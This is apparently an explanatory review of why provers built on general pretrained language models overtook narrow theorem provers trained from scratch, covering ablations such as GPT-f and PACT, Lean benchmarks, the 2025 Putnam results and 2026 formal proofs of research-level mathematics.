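# Why general pretraining outcompeted narrow mathematical solvers trained from scratch

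## What is a narrow mathematical solver, and what does general pretraining add?

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, date the first attempts, by Allen Newell and other AI pioneers, to the 1950s. For decades afterwards, people wrote the search rules by hand. In the 2010s, researchers began training neural networks to guide the search, at first only on formal proofs. Networks first trained on large amounts of ordinary text and code later outperformed these. By 2026, general-purpose language models could match or beat specialised provers on some tests when given a proof checker.

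A narrow mathematical solver is a system that learns almost entirely from mathematics, or doesn't learn at all. In general pretraining, a network learns to predict text of all kinds, including text about people, computers and AI, before it gets any training in proof. This clearly helps a system hold a conversation, but it is much less obvious why it should help one prove theorems, since a machine can check a proof without any knowledge of the world.

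### Formal proofs

A *formal proof* is written in a computer language, in enough detail for a program to check every step. *Informal mathematics* is what people write for each other in papers, textbooks and forums, and it leaves out steps the author expects the reader to fill in. People write formal proofs in software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Metamath, Isabelle or HOL Light. A *goal* is a statement that still needs a proof. The user or a machine applies a *tactic*, a command that either proves the goal or replaces it with simpler goals. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

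Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give a tiny example from Metamath, the proof assistant for which they built their prover GPT-f. Metamath has only one kind of tactic. The user picks a theorem that is already in the library and substitutes expressions for its variables until its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, after the same substitution, become the new goals. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, one can use the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other:

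```
Goal:          (3 + 2) = 5
Theorem:       if A = B and B = C, then A = C
Substitution:  A is (3 + 2),  B is (4 + 1),  C is 5
New goals:     (3 + 2) = (4 + 1)
               (4 + 1) = 5
```

The second new goal is Metamath's definition of 5, so it closes at once. The first takes a few more steps. 2 is 1 + 1, so 3 + 2 is 3 + (1 + 1), which regroups as (3 + 1) + 1, and 3 + 1 is 4.

A program can read A and C off the goal, but B doesn't appear there, so something has to come up with 4 + 1. The theorem also applies if B is 6 − 1 or 700 − 695, but the new goals then lead nowhere useful. Polu and Sutskever thought that this inability to produce original terms might be a major limitation of automated provers compared with humans. They tried a language model for this reason, since it can write any expression.

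Metamath works in very small steps. In the practice proofs that Polu and Sutskever generated by program, adding three-digit numbers took 19 steps on average, while other proof assistants generally need one step. Lean works in larger steps called tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes these as small programs that build up the underlying proof, which a component called the kernel then verifies. The kernel is a short piece of code. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times).

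Even so, the kernel checks only that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, not that this statement is the one people care about. It is therefore a near-perfect test of a proof only if someone has stated the problem correctly. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained this limit in November 2026, just after Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, and separate programs validated the proof.

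### How a prover learns

A neural network turns an input (here, a goal) into an output (a tactic) by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A network that learns *from scratch* starts with random weights, so its first tactics are gibberish.

*Pretraining* gives the network a better start. Engineers cut a large corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, so the corpus can be enormous. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. For a prover, this set often pairs each goal in a person's formal proof with the tactic that person used on it.

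Both stages teach the network to imitate existing text. *Reinforcement learning* lets it learn from its own attempts, which a proof checker can grade in formal mathematics. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used a simple version called expert iteration in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. At each goal, their network proposed eight tactics, Lean ran them, and a search program moved on to the most promising of the resulting goals, up to 512 goals per attempt. The team added the successful proofs to the training data, retrained the network, and ran it again on the same list of statements, which did not need to come with proofs. After eight rounds on theorems from Mathlib, the network proved 62.6% of Mathlib theorems outside the training set with one attempt each, up from 56.3%.

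That loop does not require any particular pretraining. Polu and colleagues' network was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of web text and then on 72 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The loop can also start from random weights, as DeepMind did for board games. Reinforcement learning and pretraining are therefore separate choices, although nearly every strong prover combines them.

### Five degrees of narrowness

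Researchers usually sort provers by how they work. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), for instance, divides Lean systems based on language models into specialised provers, tool-using agents and multi-stage systems. Sorting systems by their training data is more useful for understanding what general pretraining adds, because that data limits what a system could have learned about people, computers or itself.

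The narrowest solvers are *hand-written symbolic provers*, which are not trained on any text. Chen and Jiang trace their development from early exhaustive methods to the algebraic method of the mathematician Wu Wenjun. Such a program contains only what a programmer put there, and a programmer who wants a geometry prover has no reason to include a description of the program or its users.

*From-scratch solvers* start from random weights and learn only from formal or machine-generated problems and proofs. Holophrasm and MetaGen-IL, two early provers for Metamath, each used three small networks: one to estimate whether a goal was worth pursuing, one to choose a theorem and one to fill in the substitution. MetaGen-IL had about 300,000 weights in total. DeepMind's later AlphaGeometry pairs a symbolic engine with a language model trained on over 100 million synthetic geometry problems. The training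 examples for these solvers are goals and proof steps, and they don't describe people, computers or neural networks, although a library of formal proofs does carry traces of the people who wrote it in its choice of theorems and abbreviations.

That changes with *domain pretraining*, meaning pretraining on mathematics and code only. Polu and Sutskever's mathematical corpus, WebMath, drew a third of its training mix from the code-sharing site GitHub, a third from mathematics papers and a third from a question-and-answer forum. Forum posts are conversations between people, and public code includes programs that build and train neural networks, often with comments explaining them. A network trained on this mix could learn a fair amount about computers and something about their users, even without general web text. Polu and Sutskever's own WebMath models are not a pure case, because they were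 trained on general web text first. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose proving network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics before fine-tuning on Mathlib and reinforcement learning in Lean. A version of the general model Gemini translated the practice problems into Lean, so general pretraining contributed to the project even though the prover itself had none.

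*Specialised provers tuned from general models* are trained on broad data before being tuned for a narrow task. Well-known examples are the DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover families, though their pretraining data differs. *LAMP* (2026) describes such systems as large language models fine-tuned to write Lean proofs, whole or step by step, and notes evidence that they do worse in unfamiliar areas of mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives some reason to think that heavy tuning may hide general abilities rather than erase them. Its experiment gave Goedel-Prover-V2, already specialised, a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of tool use in Lean. The model then looked up theorems and used them in its proofs. In one run, 45 of the 48 problems it solved on the ProofNet benchmark had a retrieved theorem in the final proof. The experiment covered only tool use,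 so whether the same holds for what the original model absorbed about people and AI is a guess.

*General models with tools* are the least narrow. No one tunes them for a particular proof language. They get a proof assistant, usually a way to search its library, and the chance to revise. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connects Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to Lean and several theorem-search tools. *LEAP* (2026) has general models write an informal plan and then correct the formal proof using Lean's error messages. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler agent that alternates between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them. It reproduced the solutions that the paper's best agent found to open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

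*MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for Lean provers, shows why the definition includes tools. It found only modest accuracy for the general models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1, and emphasized effective interaction with the proof assistant. As for reading, a general model's corpus includes explanations of how language models work, news about the companies that make them, and fiction about machines that think. Its instructions may also describe its tools and task. The model therefore has all the material for a *self-model*, a representation of oneself as a system, though having read about language models is not the same as having one.

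### The comparison with Go

The narrow approach's success in Go suggested that it would do well in mathematics. Go also has a perfect test of success, because the rules settle who won. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It also beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but added human data and features, by 89 to 11.

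Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of human data. The team trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict expert moves. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. Imitating people was therefore unnecessary in Go, and apparently a handicap. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the result to chess with AlphaZero, which also started from random weights and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training.

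Polu and Sutskever had this precedent in mind when they called theorem proving "somewhat analogous to learning to play Go", but the same paper reported that pretraining on web text helped, and the field moved further in that direction. In *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark of category theory in Lean, an agent running the general model GPT-5.2 with at most four rounds of revision solved more problems than specialised provers did with 32 attempts each. Its lead was clearest on the harder problems. This is weaker evidence than the Go matches, because the systems differ in much besides their training text and many specialised provers were also built from language models. The result therefore does not show how a modern solver trained from scratch would have fared.

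In 2022, Polu and colleagues named two gaps in the analogy. First, a Go player chooses among at most 361 points or passes, while a prover chooses from an infinite set of tactics, because a tactic may contain an expression that the prover has to invent, like the 4 + 1 above. Second, a prover has no opponent. In self-play a network always faces a player of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as it improves. A prover given a statement that is far too hard only fails, and nothing in the setup supplies an easier one to practise on. Hubert and colleagues add that mathematics has no single starting position from which all its problems follow, as Go does with its empty board.

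Narrow solvers may also lack breadth. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A single prover for algebra, topology and number theory would be like one network that had to play many games, including some whose rules nobody has written down yet.

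These differences explain why nobody could simply run AlphaZero on Lean, but not why general pretraining would solve the problem. A language model trained only on formal proofs can invent expressions, and a program can generate practice problems, as one did for AlphaGeometry, so neither difficulty clearly requires a model that has read about politics, cooking and other AI systems.

Why general models won matters to people who want a *self-ignorant prover*, one with no representation of itself as a system, of its makers or of its situation. A solver trained from scratch comes close to this by construction, unlike a general model. If general models won only because they were cheaper to build on, someone with enough money could still build a strong self-ignorant prover. But if strong reasoning needs what general training provides, such a prover may be impossible.

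## How far have general models overtaken narrow solvers?

The rise of general models involved two separate contests. Between about 2020 and 2022, pretrained provers competed with networks trained from scratch. In 2025 and 2026, general models with tools competed with specialised provers, most of which had started out as general models.

### Pretrained provers against from-scratch networks

The from-scratch networks that lost were very small. GPT-f, which OpenAI pretrained on web text, proved more Metamath theorems than MetaGen-IL, which had 300,000 weights, and Polu and colleagues applied the same method to Lean in 2022. Networks were also getting larger. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) lists the 2022 prover Hypertree Proof Search at 600 million weights, about 2,000 times as many as MetaGen-IL. Because network size and the breadth of training text increased together, these results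 alone don't show which of them mattered.

### What went into the specialised provers

By 2025 the best-known specialised provers were large language models, and their makers used general models at several stages. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion weights, to write Lean.

DeepSeek-V3 also supplied some of the training material. The team prompted it to reason through a hard theorem in ordinary language, break the proof into smaller claims, and write each claim in Lean with a placeholder for its proof. A smaller prover then tried to fill the placeholders. When it filled all of them, the team joined the pieces into a complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning to make one training example. The team trained the network on hundreds of these examples and a larger set of plain Lean proofs before starting reinforcement learning. They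 used DeepSeek-V3 only for sketches because general models were known to struggle with complete Lean proofs.

Goedel-Prover-V2 drew on an even wider mix of models. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of Alibaba's general Qwen3 models on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had written. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced the first 50,000 examples for the program that translated practice problems into Lean. Qwen3 wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed and harder versions of those it had solved.

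The evidence about Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover is less direct. According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina-Prover's makers collected formal proofs with their informal counterparts, then had general reasoning models write the reasoning connecting the two. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) lists all four families as distilled from leading language models, meaning they were trained on those models' outputs. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes its Lean prover as a large language model specialised in formal reasoning. The separate geometry system released with it started from a ByteDance model extensively pretrained on code and mathematics.

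None of the four is a narrow solver trained from scratch. The competition in 2025 and 2026 was mostly between general models trained further on Lean and general models given tools and time to revise.

### The Putnam competition of 2025

The Putnam competition sets North American undergraduates twelve problems each December, in two sessions that run from A1 to A6 and from B1 to B6, roughly in order of difficulty. Several AI systems attempted the 2025 problems in Lean:

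| System | Solved | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 10 | tuned proof-search model with an informal reasoner |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | 11 | specialised prover with tools |
| AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | 12 | closed system of many cooperating agents |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | general models with tools |

*Numina-Lean-Agent* is the clearest case of a general system, since it used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and no further training. Internet search was turned off. AxiomProver's perfect score is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell how much its developers tuned the system.

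The agent's results depended heavily on models other than Claude. With the Lean tools but without a separate informal prover, the agent solved only 4 problems. The team then added two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the score to 11. One wrote a solution in ordinary mathematical language, and the other checked it three times and sent back any errors, for up to 20 rounds. Revising a solution also worked better than making new attempts on B4, where five rounds of correction led to a formal proof and ten independent informal solutions did not.

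A5 was the last problem solved. The agent kept getting stuck on one key lemma, and the team suspected that the long record of earlier work was distracting the model. They gave the lemma to a separate agent, which got an informal hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and then wrote the Lean proof.

Numina-Lean-Agent beat Seed-Prover 1.5 by only that one problem, and the two systems worked under different limits. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allowed each problem the equivalent of up to 40 days of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip, spread over many chips, and no solved problem took longer than nine hours. Numina-Lean-Agent needed 34 hours for A5, on about twenty times its usual budget, and 13 hours for B6, so with a nine-hour limit it would have solved 10. But it ran one step at a time while Seed-Prover 1.5 ran many searches in parallel, so comparing times favours Seed-Prover 1.5.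 The fairest reading is that the two systems drew, and that general models reached the level of the best specialised prover even though the people who assembled the system did not train them on Lean.

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the problems were new. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, before the contest. GPT-5.2 came out a few days after the contest, so a leak is slightly harder to rule out for the hint on A5, though companies normally stop collecting training text well before a release.

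### Unfamiliar mathematics

General models have a clearer lead in areas that competitions rarely cover. *LeanCat* contains 100 theorems from category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them. A system given several attempts gets credit if any one succeeds.

| System | Conditions | Solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 72B | 32 attempts | 2 |
| StepFun-Prover 32B | 32 attempts | 5 |
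| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 32 attempts | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 671B | 32 attempts | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 4 attempts | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 4 attempts | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 agent, problem in English only | up to 4 rounds | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 agent, problem in English and Lean | up to 4 rounds | 24 |

Without tools, GPT-5.2 did about as well as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 while using an eighth as many attempts. Most of its advantage appeared once it could search Mathlib, read Lean's error messages and try again. A test on Gemini 3 Pro separated the effect of search from that of error messages and revision. Without any of these, Gemini proved 8 theorems in four attempts. It proved 12 when it could read error messages and revise its proofs, and 20 when it could also search.

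The study compared general models running in an agent with tools to specialised provers without tools, and did not test a specialised prover in the same agent. The agent also had an English statement of each problem, which the provers did not. Goedel-Prover-V2 quickly recovered its ability to use tools after light fine-tuning, which suggests that specialised provers might have gained from the same help.

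Outdated knowledge of Mathlib may also explain some of the failures. The developers tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean 4.9, while LeanCat uses a version of Mathlib for Lean 4.19. Breen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated almost two months before the model's release. A model with a search tool can look up the current name, so part of the gap may come from outdated knowledge rather than weaker reasoning.

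*LeanCat* proposes another cause, that the specialised provers had adapted too closely to olympiad problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 9 of the 20 easy theorems and none of the other 80. The difficulty labels work against the general models, because half of each theorem's score depended on how many of them had proved it with the agent, and each proof made the theorem count as easier. GPT-5.2's agent still proved 10 of the 40 medium theorems and one of the 40 hard ones.

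Breen and colleagues found the same pattern with Ax-Prover, which gives Claude Sonnet 4 a set of Lean tools and is unrelated to AxiomProver. They tested it on competition problems from the NuminaMath-LEAN collection and on two sets of their own, one from an algebra textbook and one on quantum theory.

| Test | Sonnet 4 with tools | Sonnet 4 alone | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
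| Competition problems (300) | 51% | 5% | 28% | 31% |
| Abstract algebra (100) | 64% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Quantum theory (134) | 96% | 40% | 61% | 57% |

The general model lost to both specialised provers on every test without tools, but beat them on every test with tools. This is close to a controlled comparison, except that the tools also came with far more chances to correct mistakes. Breen and colleagues gave each system one attempt, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had to write the whole proof without feedback, while Ax-Prover, the general model with tools, could make up to 200 calls to the model over 25 minutes. On the hardest group of competition problems, Ax-Prover used its tools about 100 times per problem, including about 30 checks for errors.

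Kimina-Prover's 31% on the competition problems should be set aside. A third of the sample came from problems it had already proved during training and the rest from problems it had not proved, so the design of the sample largely fixed its score. The quantum theory result is more informative. Mathlib has no definitions for many physical concepts, so each file supplies its own, and a prover has to work with terms that did not appear in its training. Breen and colleagues think narrow tuning hurts most here.

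The ranking changes on PutnamBench, a collection of 660 older Putnam problems in Lean. Ax-Prover, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 92 of them. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 with 1,024. But the first Seed-Prover had solved more than 300, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports 580. Hilbert, which pairs a general reasoning model with a specialised Lean prover, solved 462. At the end of 2025, a specialised prover using a lot of compute was still far ahead of Ax-Prover on familiar competition mathematics.

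Leakage is harder to rule out on these tests than on Putnam 2025. PutnamBench includes problems from as far back as 1962, and the LeanCat and algebra problems come mostly from standard textbooks. The training data of a general model probably included informal solutions to many of them, even where no Lean proof was public. But the specialised provers were built on base models trained on much the same material, so earlier exposure can't easily explain the whole gap.

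### The 2025 olympiad

*Aristotle* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal performance at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with solutions written in ordinary language instead of formal proofs and marked by human judges. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, while DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think that it had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, so only OpenAI's result strictly belongs to a general model. Companies train even their general-purpose reasoning models heavily on mathematical problems.

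Outside researchers got nearly as far with publicly available models. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe a pipeline in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5 writes, checks and repairs solutions. It solved five of the six problems, well above what the models managed without it.

Specialised systems matched this in Lean. Aristotle reached gold level, and Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems. Its geometry engine solved the geometry problem in two seconds after people had translated it into the engine's own language. For two of the others, the Lean prover needed its highest-compute setting. For each, it generated thousands of conjectures, tried to prove or disprove them, and over several days collected facts for the final proof.

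These results don't show which approach is better, because writing formal proofs and writing informal ones are different tasks. *Seed-Prover 1.5* acknowledges that working in Lean is a heavy burden and that language models write very rigorous informal proofs. It still considers formal proving worth pursuing, mainly because Lean gives a learning system reliable feedback. Another reason, given in *Aristotle*, is that checking a complicated informal proof can be almost as hard for a person as finding one.

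### Research-level proofs in 2026

General abilities matter more for research problems than for competition problems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* listed 15 Erdős problems that its system had solved, but said that they were relatively easy or that the system had proved only simplified versions. It argued that competition problems are designed to be solvable without knowledge of particular research papers, whereas progress in research usually depends on finding and combining results from many papers. General pretraining is an obvious way to prepare a model for finding and reading them.

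Ju and colleagues' system used GPT-5.4, inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to work on a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. A search engine covering about 13.6 million mathematical statements turned up a key result from an older paper, and the agent built an informal proof around it. A second agent translated the proof into Lean and filled in gaps. Both Lean and Comparator, a separate checking tool from the Lean project, accepted the finished proof.

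The program around the model may have mattered as much as the model itself. On another research problem, the informal agent found a proof with GPT-5.4, while the newer GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web page, gave a completely wrong one. This is only one problem, so it is not much evidence.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 was far larger and is harder to assess. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI supplied Lean code for only 290 of the papers. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

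Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but in November nobody had yet checked all of it systematically. Some independent checking had begun. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of the projects to compare their style with Mathlib's. He found that many of the intermediate claims were not useful, since 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with these claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Compiling the projects did not show that their theorems match the ones in the papers. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the system that wrote the papers is not public, so outsiders can't examine it or confirm how general its training was.

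Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups also raises the question of who has checked the statement. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A proof's size can make checking harder too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

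Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is larger still, but its statement is easier to trust because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. He announced the proof on 20 November without a conventional written version, which he said would be too long for any person to check. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, the Hindustan Times reports. Claude is a general model, but a professional mathematician was working with it, so the result is strong evidence of what the two can do together and weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

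Specialised systems have also produced results in research mathematics. Ju and colleagues note that Aristotle and AxiomProver have both formalised solutions to open Erdős problems, and that AxiomProver has also proved an open conjecture about numerical semigroups. No one has tested these systems and the general models on the same open problems under the same conditions, so these results can't show which approach is better.

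### The missing contestant

None of these contests in 2025 and 2026 included a from-scratch solver with the computing budget of a leading AI company. The closest system was AlphaProof, whose proving network was pretrained only on code and mathematics. It solved 56% of PutnamBench, while Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88%. But AlphaProof's network had still learned from human text, and the two systems also searched and used tools differently.

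A direct test would start one network from random weights and another from a general model, then give both the same tools, version of Mathlib, computing budget and new problems. The budget would have to include the computing used for general pretraining, or the second network would have used much more than the first.

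## How much does pretraining help when little else changes?

Researchers can come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining with an *ablation*, in which they train the same kind of network several times, change one ingredient, and compare the results. Comparing finished systems can't isolate it, because they also differ in size, search and tools. Teams ran several ablations between 2020 and 2023, when provers were small enough to train many versions.

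### The GPT-f experiment

Polu and Sutskever split the roughly 38,000 proofs in Metamath's main library into about 3 million steps. They held back about 1,000 theorems to compare models and another 1,000 for a final test. Every model had the same design and used the same search, with 32 suggested steps per goal, 128 goals per attempt and four attempts per theorem.

Some models started training on Metamath from random weights. Others were first pretrained on 260 billion tokens from GPT-3's filtered version of CommonCrawl, a broad scrape of the web. Some of these were then trained on another 16 billion tokens of either GitHub code or WebMath, the mixture of code, mathematics papers and forum posts.

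| Text read before Metamath | 160 million weights | 700 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| CommonCrawl | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| CommonCrawl, then GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| CommonCrawl, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

In the larger network, pretraining added 10.98 percentage points, or about 110 of the 1,000 theorems. CommonCrawl accounted for 8.03 of those points and WebMath for the other 2.95. But WebMath was far smaller, so it added about six times as much per token, even though the network trained on it second and had already learned whatever the two datasets have in common.

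The larger network also gained more from pretraining, 10.98 points compared with 5.83 for the smaller one. Going from 160 million to 700 million weights added only 2.62 points without pretraining, but 7.77 with pretraining on CommonCrawl and WebMath. The smaller network pretrained on CommonCrawl did slightly better than the larger one trained from scratch.

The evidence for this pattern comes from only two network sizes. Polu and Sutskever also trained a network with 1.5 billion weights on WebMath, but they had no from-scratch version to compare it with. It proved 42.39% of the theorems, no better than the network with 700 million weights.

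Pretraining explains only part of GPT-f's lead over the earlier prover MetaGen-IL. On the same 1,000 theorems, MetaGen-IL proved 21.16% and GPT-f at its best proved 56.50%, about 35 points more. If the experiments are taken in order, replacing MetaGen-IL's three tiny networks with one large network trained from scratch added roughly 10 points, pretraining added 11, two rounds of learning from GPT-f's own proof attempts added 5, and a longer search with more attempts added 9. The split might have been different if the changes had come in another order, but the large network clearly beat MetaGen-IL even without pretraining.

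### The extra computing

The pretrained networks also had far more training. Counting the Metamath stage, the larger WebMath model processed about 291 billion tokens and its from-scratch counterpart about 18 billion. Because the two models are the same size, the pretrained one used about 16 times as much computing.

Training the from-scratch network for longer on the same proofs would probably not have closed the gap. The Metamath data came to about 1 billion tokens, and the network had already gone through it about 18 times. Polu and Sutskever allowed up to 32 billion tokens but ended each run once its predictions on held-back proofs stopped improving, so the from-scratch networks exhausted the useful data before they reached the computing limit.

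But computing can produce new data. GPT-f's learning loop was a form of expert iteration that also taught the network to predict which goals were provable. Two rounds raised the smaller WebMath network from 34.79% to 40.70%, a gain of 5.91 points, which is about as much as it had gained from all its pretraining. The larger network gained 4.65 points.

Polu and Sutskever reported this loop only for networks pretrained on WebMath. Searching for proofs of the whole training set took about 20,000 GPU hours. A fairer test would have given the from-scratch network extra proof search, using as much compute as pretraining on CommonCrawl took.

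Leaked answers may also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. The Metamath project publishes its library as web pages, one for each theorem, and a broad scrape of the web could include some of them. The pretrained networks might therefore have seen proofs of theorems in the test, which the from-scratch networks could not have.

### Mathematical text and general text

The GPT-f experiment can't show whether CommonCrawl's 8 points came from ordinary text, such as recipes and news stories, or from the lecture notes, homework forums and code that a scrape of the web also contains. It also didn't include a network pretrained on WebMath alone. Because CommonCrawl came first, its 8 points include any gain from material that WebMath could also have taught. A network trained on WebMath first might have gained most of the 11 points from it and little more from CommonCrawl.

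A team at Meta came closer to testing this in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022). They pretrained their network on about 6 billion tokens of mathematics papers from arXiv, hiding stretches of each paper and training the network to fill them in. Like Polu and Sutskever, they saw large gains from pretraining, but papers alone worked better than papers combined with other sources such as GitHub, Math StackExchange or CommonCrawl. They give no pass rates for this comparison, so the difference could be small.

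The two results are compatible. GPT-f was trained on general text first and then on mathematics, immediately before its Metamath training. When a team instead mixes sources in a single stage, web text can take up training time that would otherwise go to mathematics. Both results fit the view that text close to the target task helps most and that general text is useful mainly when closer text is unavailable.

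Meta's prover also shows that a strong system for its time did not need general web text. It was pretrained only on papers, while GPT-f was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of the web. With 32 attempts per theorem, Meta's prover proved 61.2% of its Metamath test theorems before it had learned from any of its own searches, and GPT-f proved 56.22% after its learning loop. Meta's prover also used a better search algorithm, so its lead can't be attributed to the corpus.

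None of these experiments compared a mathematics-only corpus with a general corpus using the same amount of compute. That would have been awkward in 2022, because matching CommonCrawl's 260 billion tokens would have required more than 40 passes through Meta's collection of papers. AlphaProof was later pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, which suggests that a run of that length is now practical.

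### Getting more out of the formal proofs

An alternative to pretraining on human text is to extract more training data from existing formal proofs, which doesn't require people to write new ones. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, tried this in Lean with a method they called PACT. They turned *proof terms*, the detailed proofs that Lean's tactics build for the kernel, into extra training tasks. For instance, the network had to fill in a hidden piece of a proof, predict the next lemma, or guess a theorem's name from its statement.

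The team trained networks of 837 million weights with and without 72 billion tokens of WebMath. The team first trained every version on the English text mixture used for GPT-3, so the experiment measures what mathematics and code add to general text. It doesn't include a network trained from scratch. The *loss* in the table measures how badly a network predicts the tactic a person used, so lower is better.

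| Formal training data | Loss without WebMath | Loss with WebMath | Proved without WebMath | Proved with WebMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's tactics only | 1.59 | 1.02 | not reported | 32.2% |
| Tactics and some PACT exercises | 1.02 | 0.93 | 40.4% | 46.0% |
| Tactics and all PACT exercises | 1.07 | 0.91 | not reported | 48.4% |

Pretraining on WebMath raised the share of theorems proved from 40.4% to 46.0% in the one case with figures both with and without it. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test had 3,071 theorems and the team averaged three runs.

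The exercises mattered more than WebMath. A network with the exercises but no WebMath proved 40.4% of the theorems, while a network with WebMath but no exercises proved 32.2%. WebMath also helped less once the network had the exercises. It cut the loss by 0.57 when added to people's tactics alone, but by only 0.09 to 0.16 when the exercises were included too. This suggests that some of what a prover gains from human mathematics is also available from formal proofs, if someone finds a way to extract it.

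Both sources helped keep the network from memorising its training data. A network trained only on people's tactics began to memorise them after about 1 billion tokens, while one also trained on the exercises kept improving for more than 70 billion. Han and colleagues tested a standard technique against memorisation in place of the exercises, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, but it raised the score only from 32.2% to 33.6%. The exercises therefore taught the network something useful besides keeping it from memorising.

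Han and colleagues also tested their best network on 2,807 theorems added to Mathlib after they had collected their data, which limits the risk of leaked answers. The network proved 37.1% of these, down from 48.4% on the older test. A simple search through a fixed list of tactics proved 21.8% of the new theorems, compared with 9.9% of the old ones, so the new theorems were not harder in every way. Han and colleagues attribute the network's drop to definitions it had never seen, though some leakage in the older test could also have contributed. They did not run the version without WebMath on the new theorems, so this test can't show whether WebMath's advantage held.

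### When formal data is plentiful

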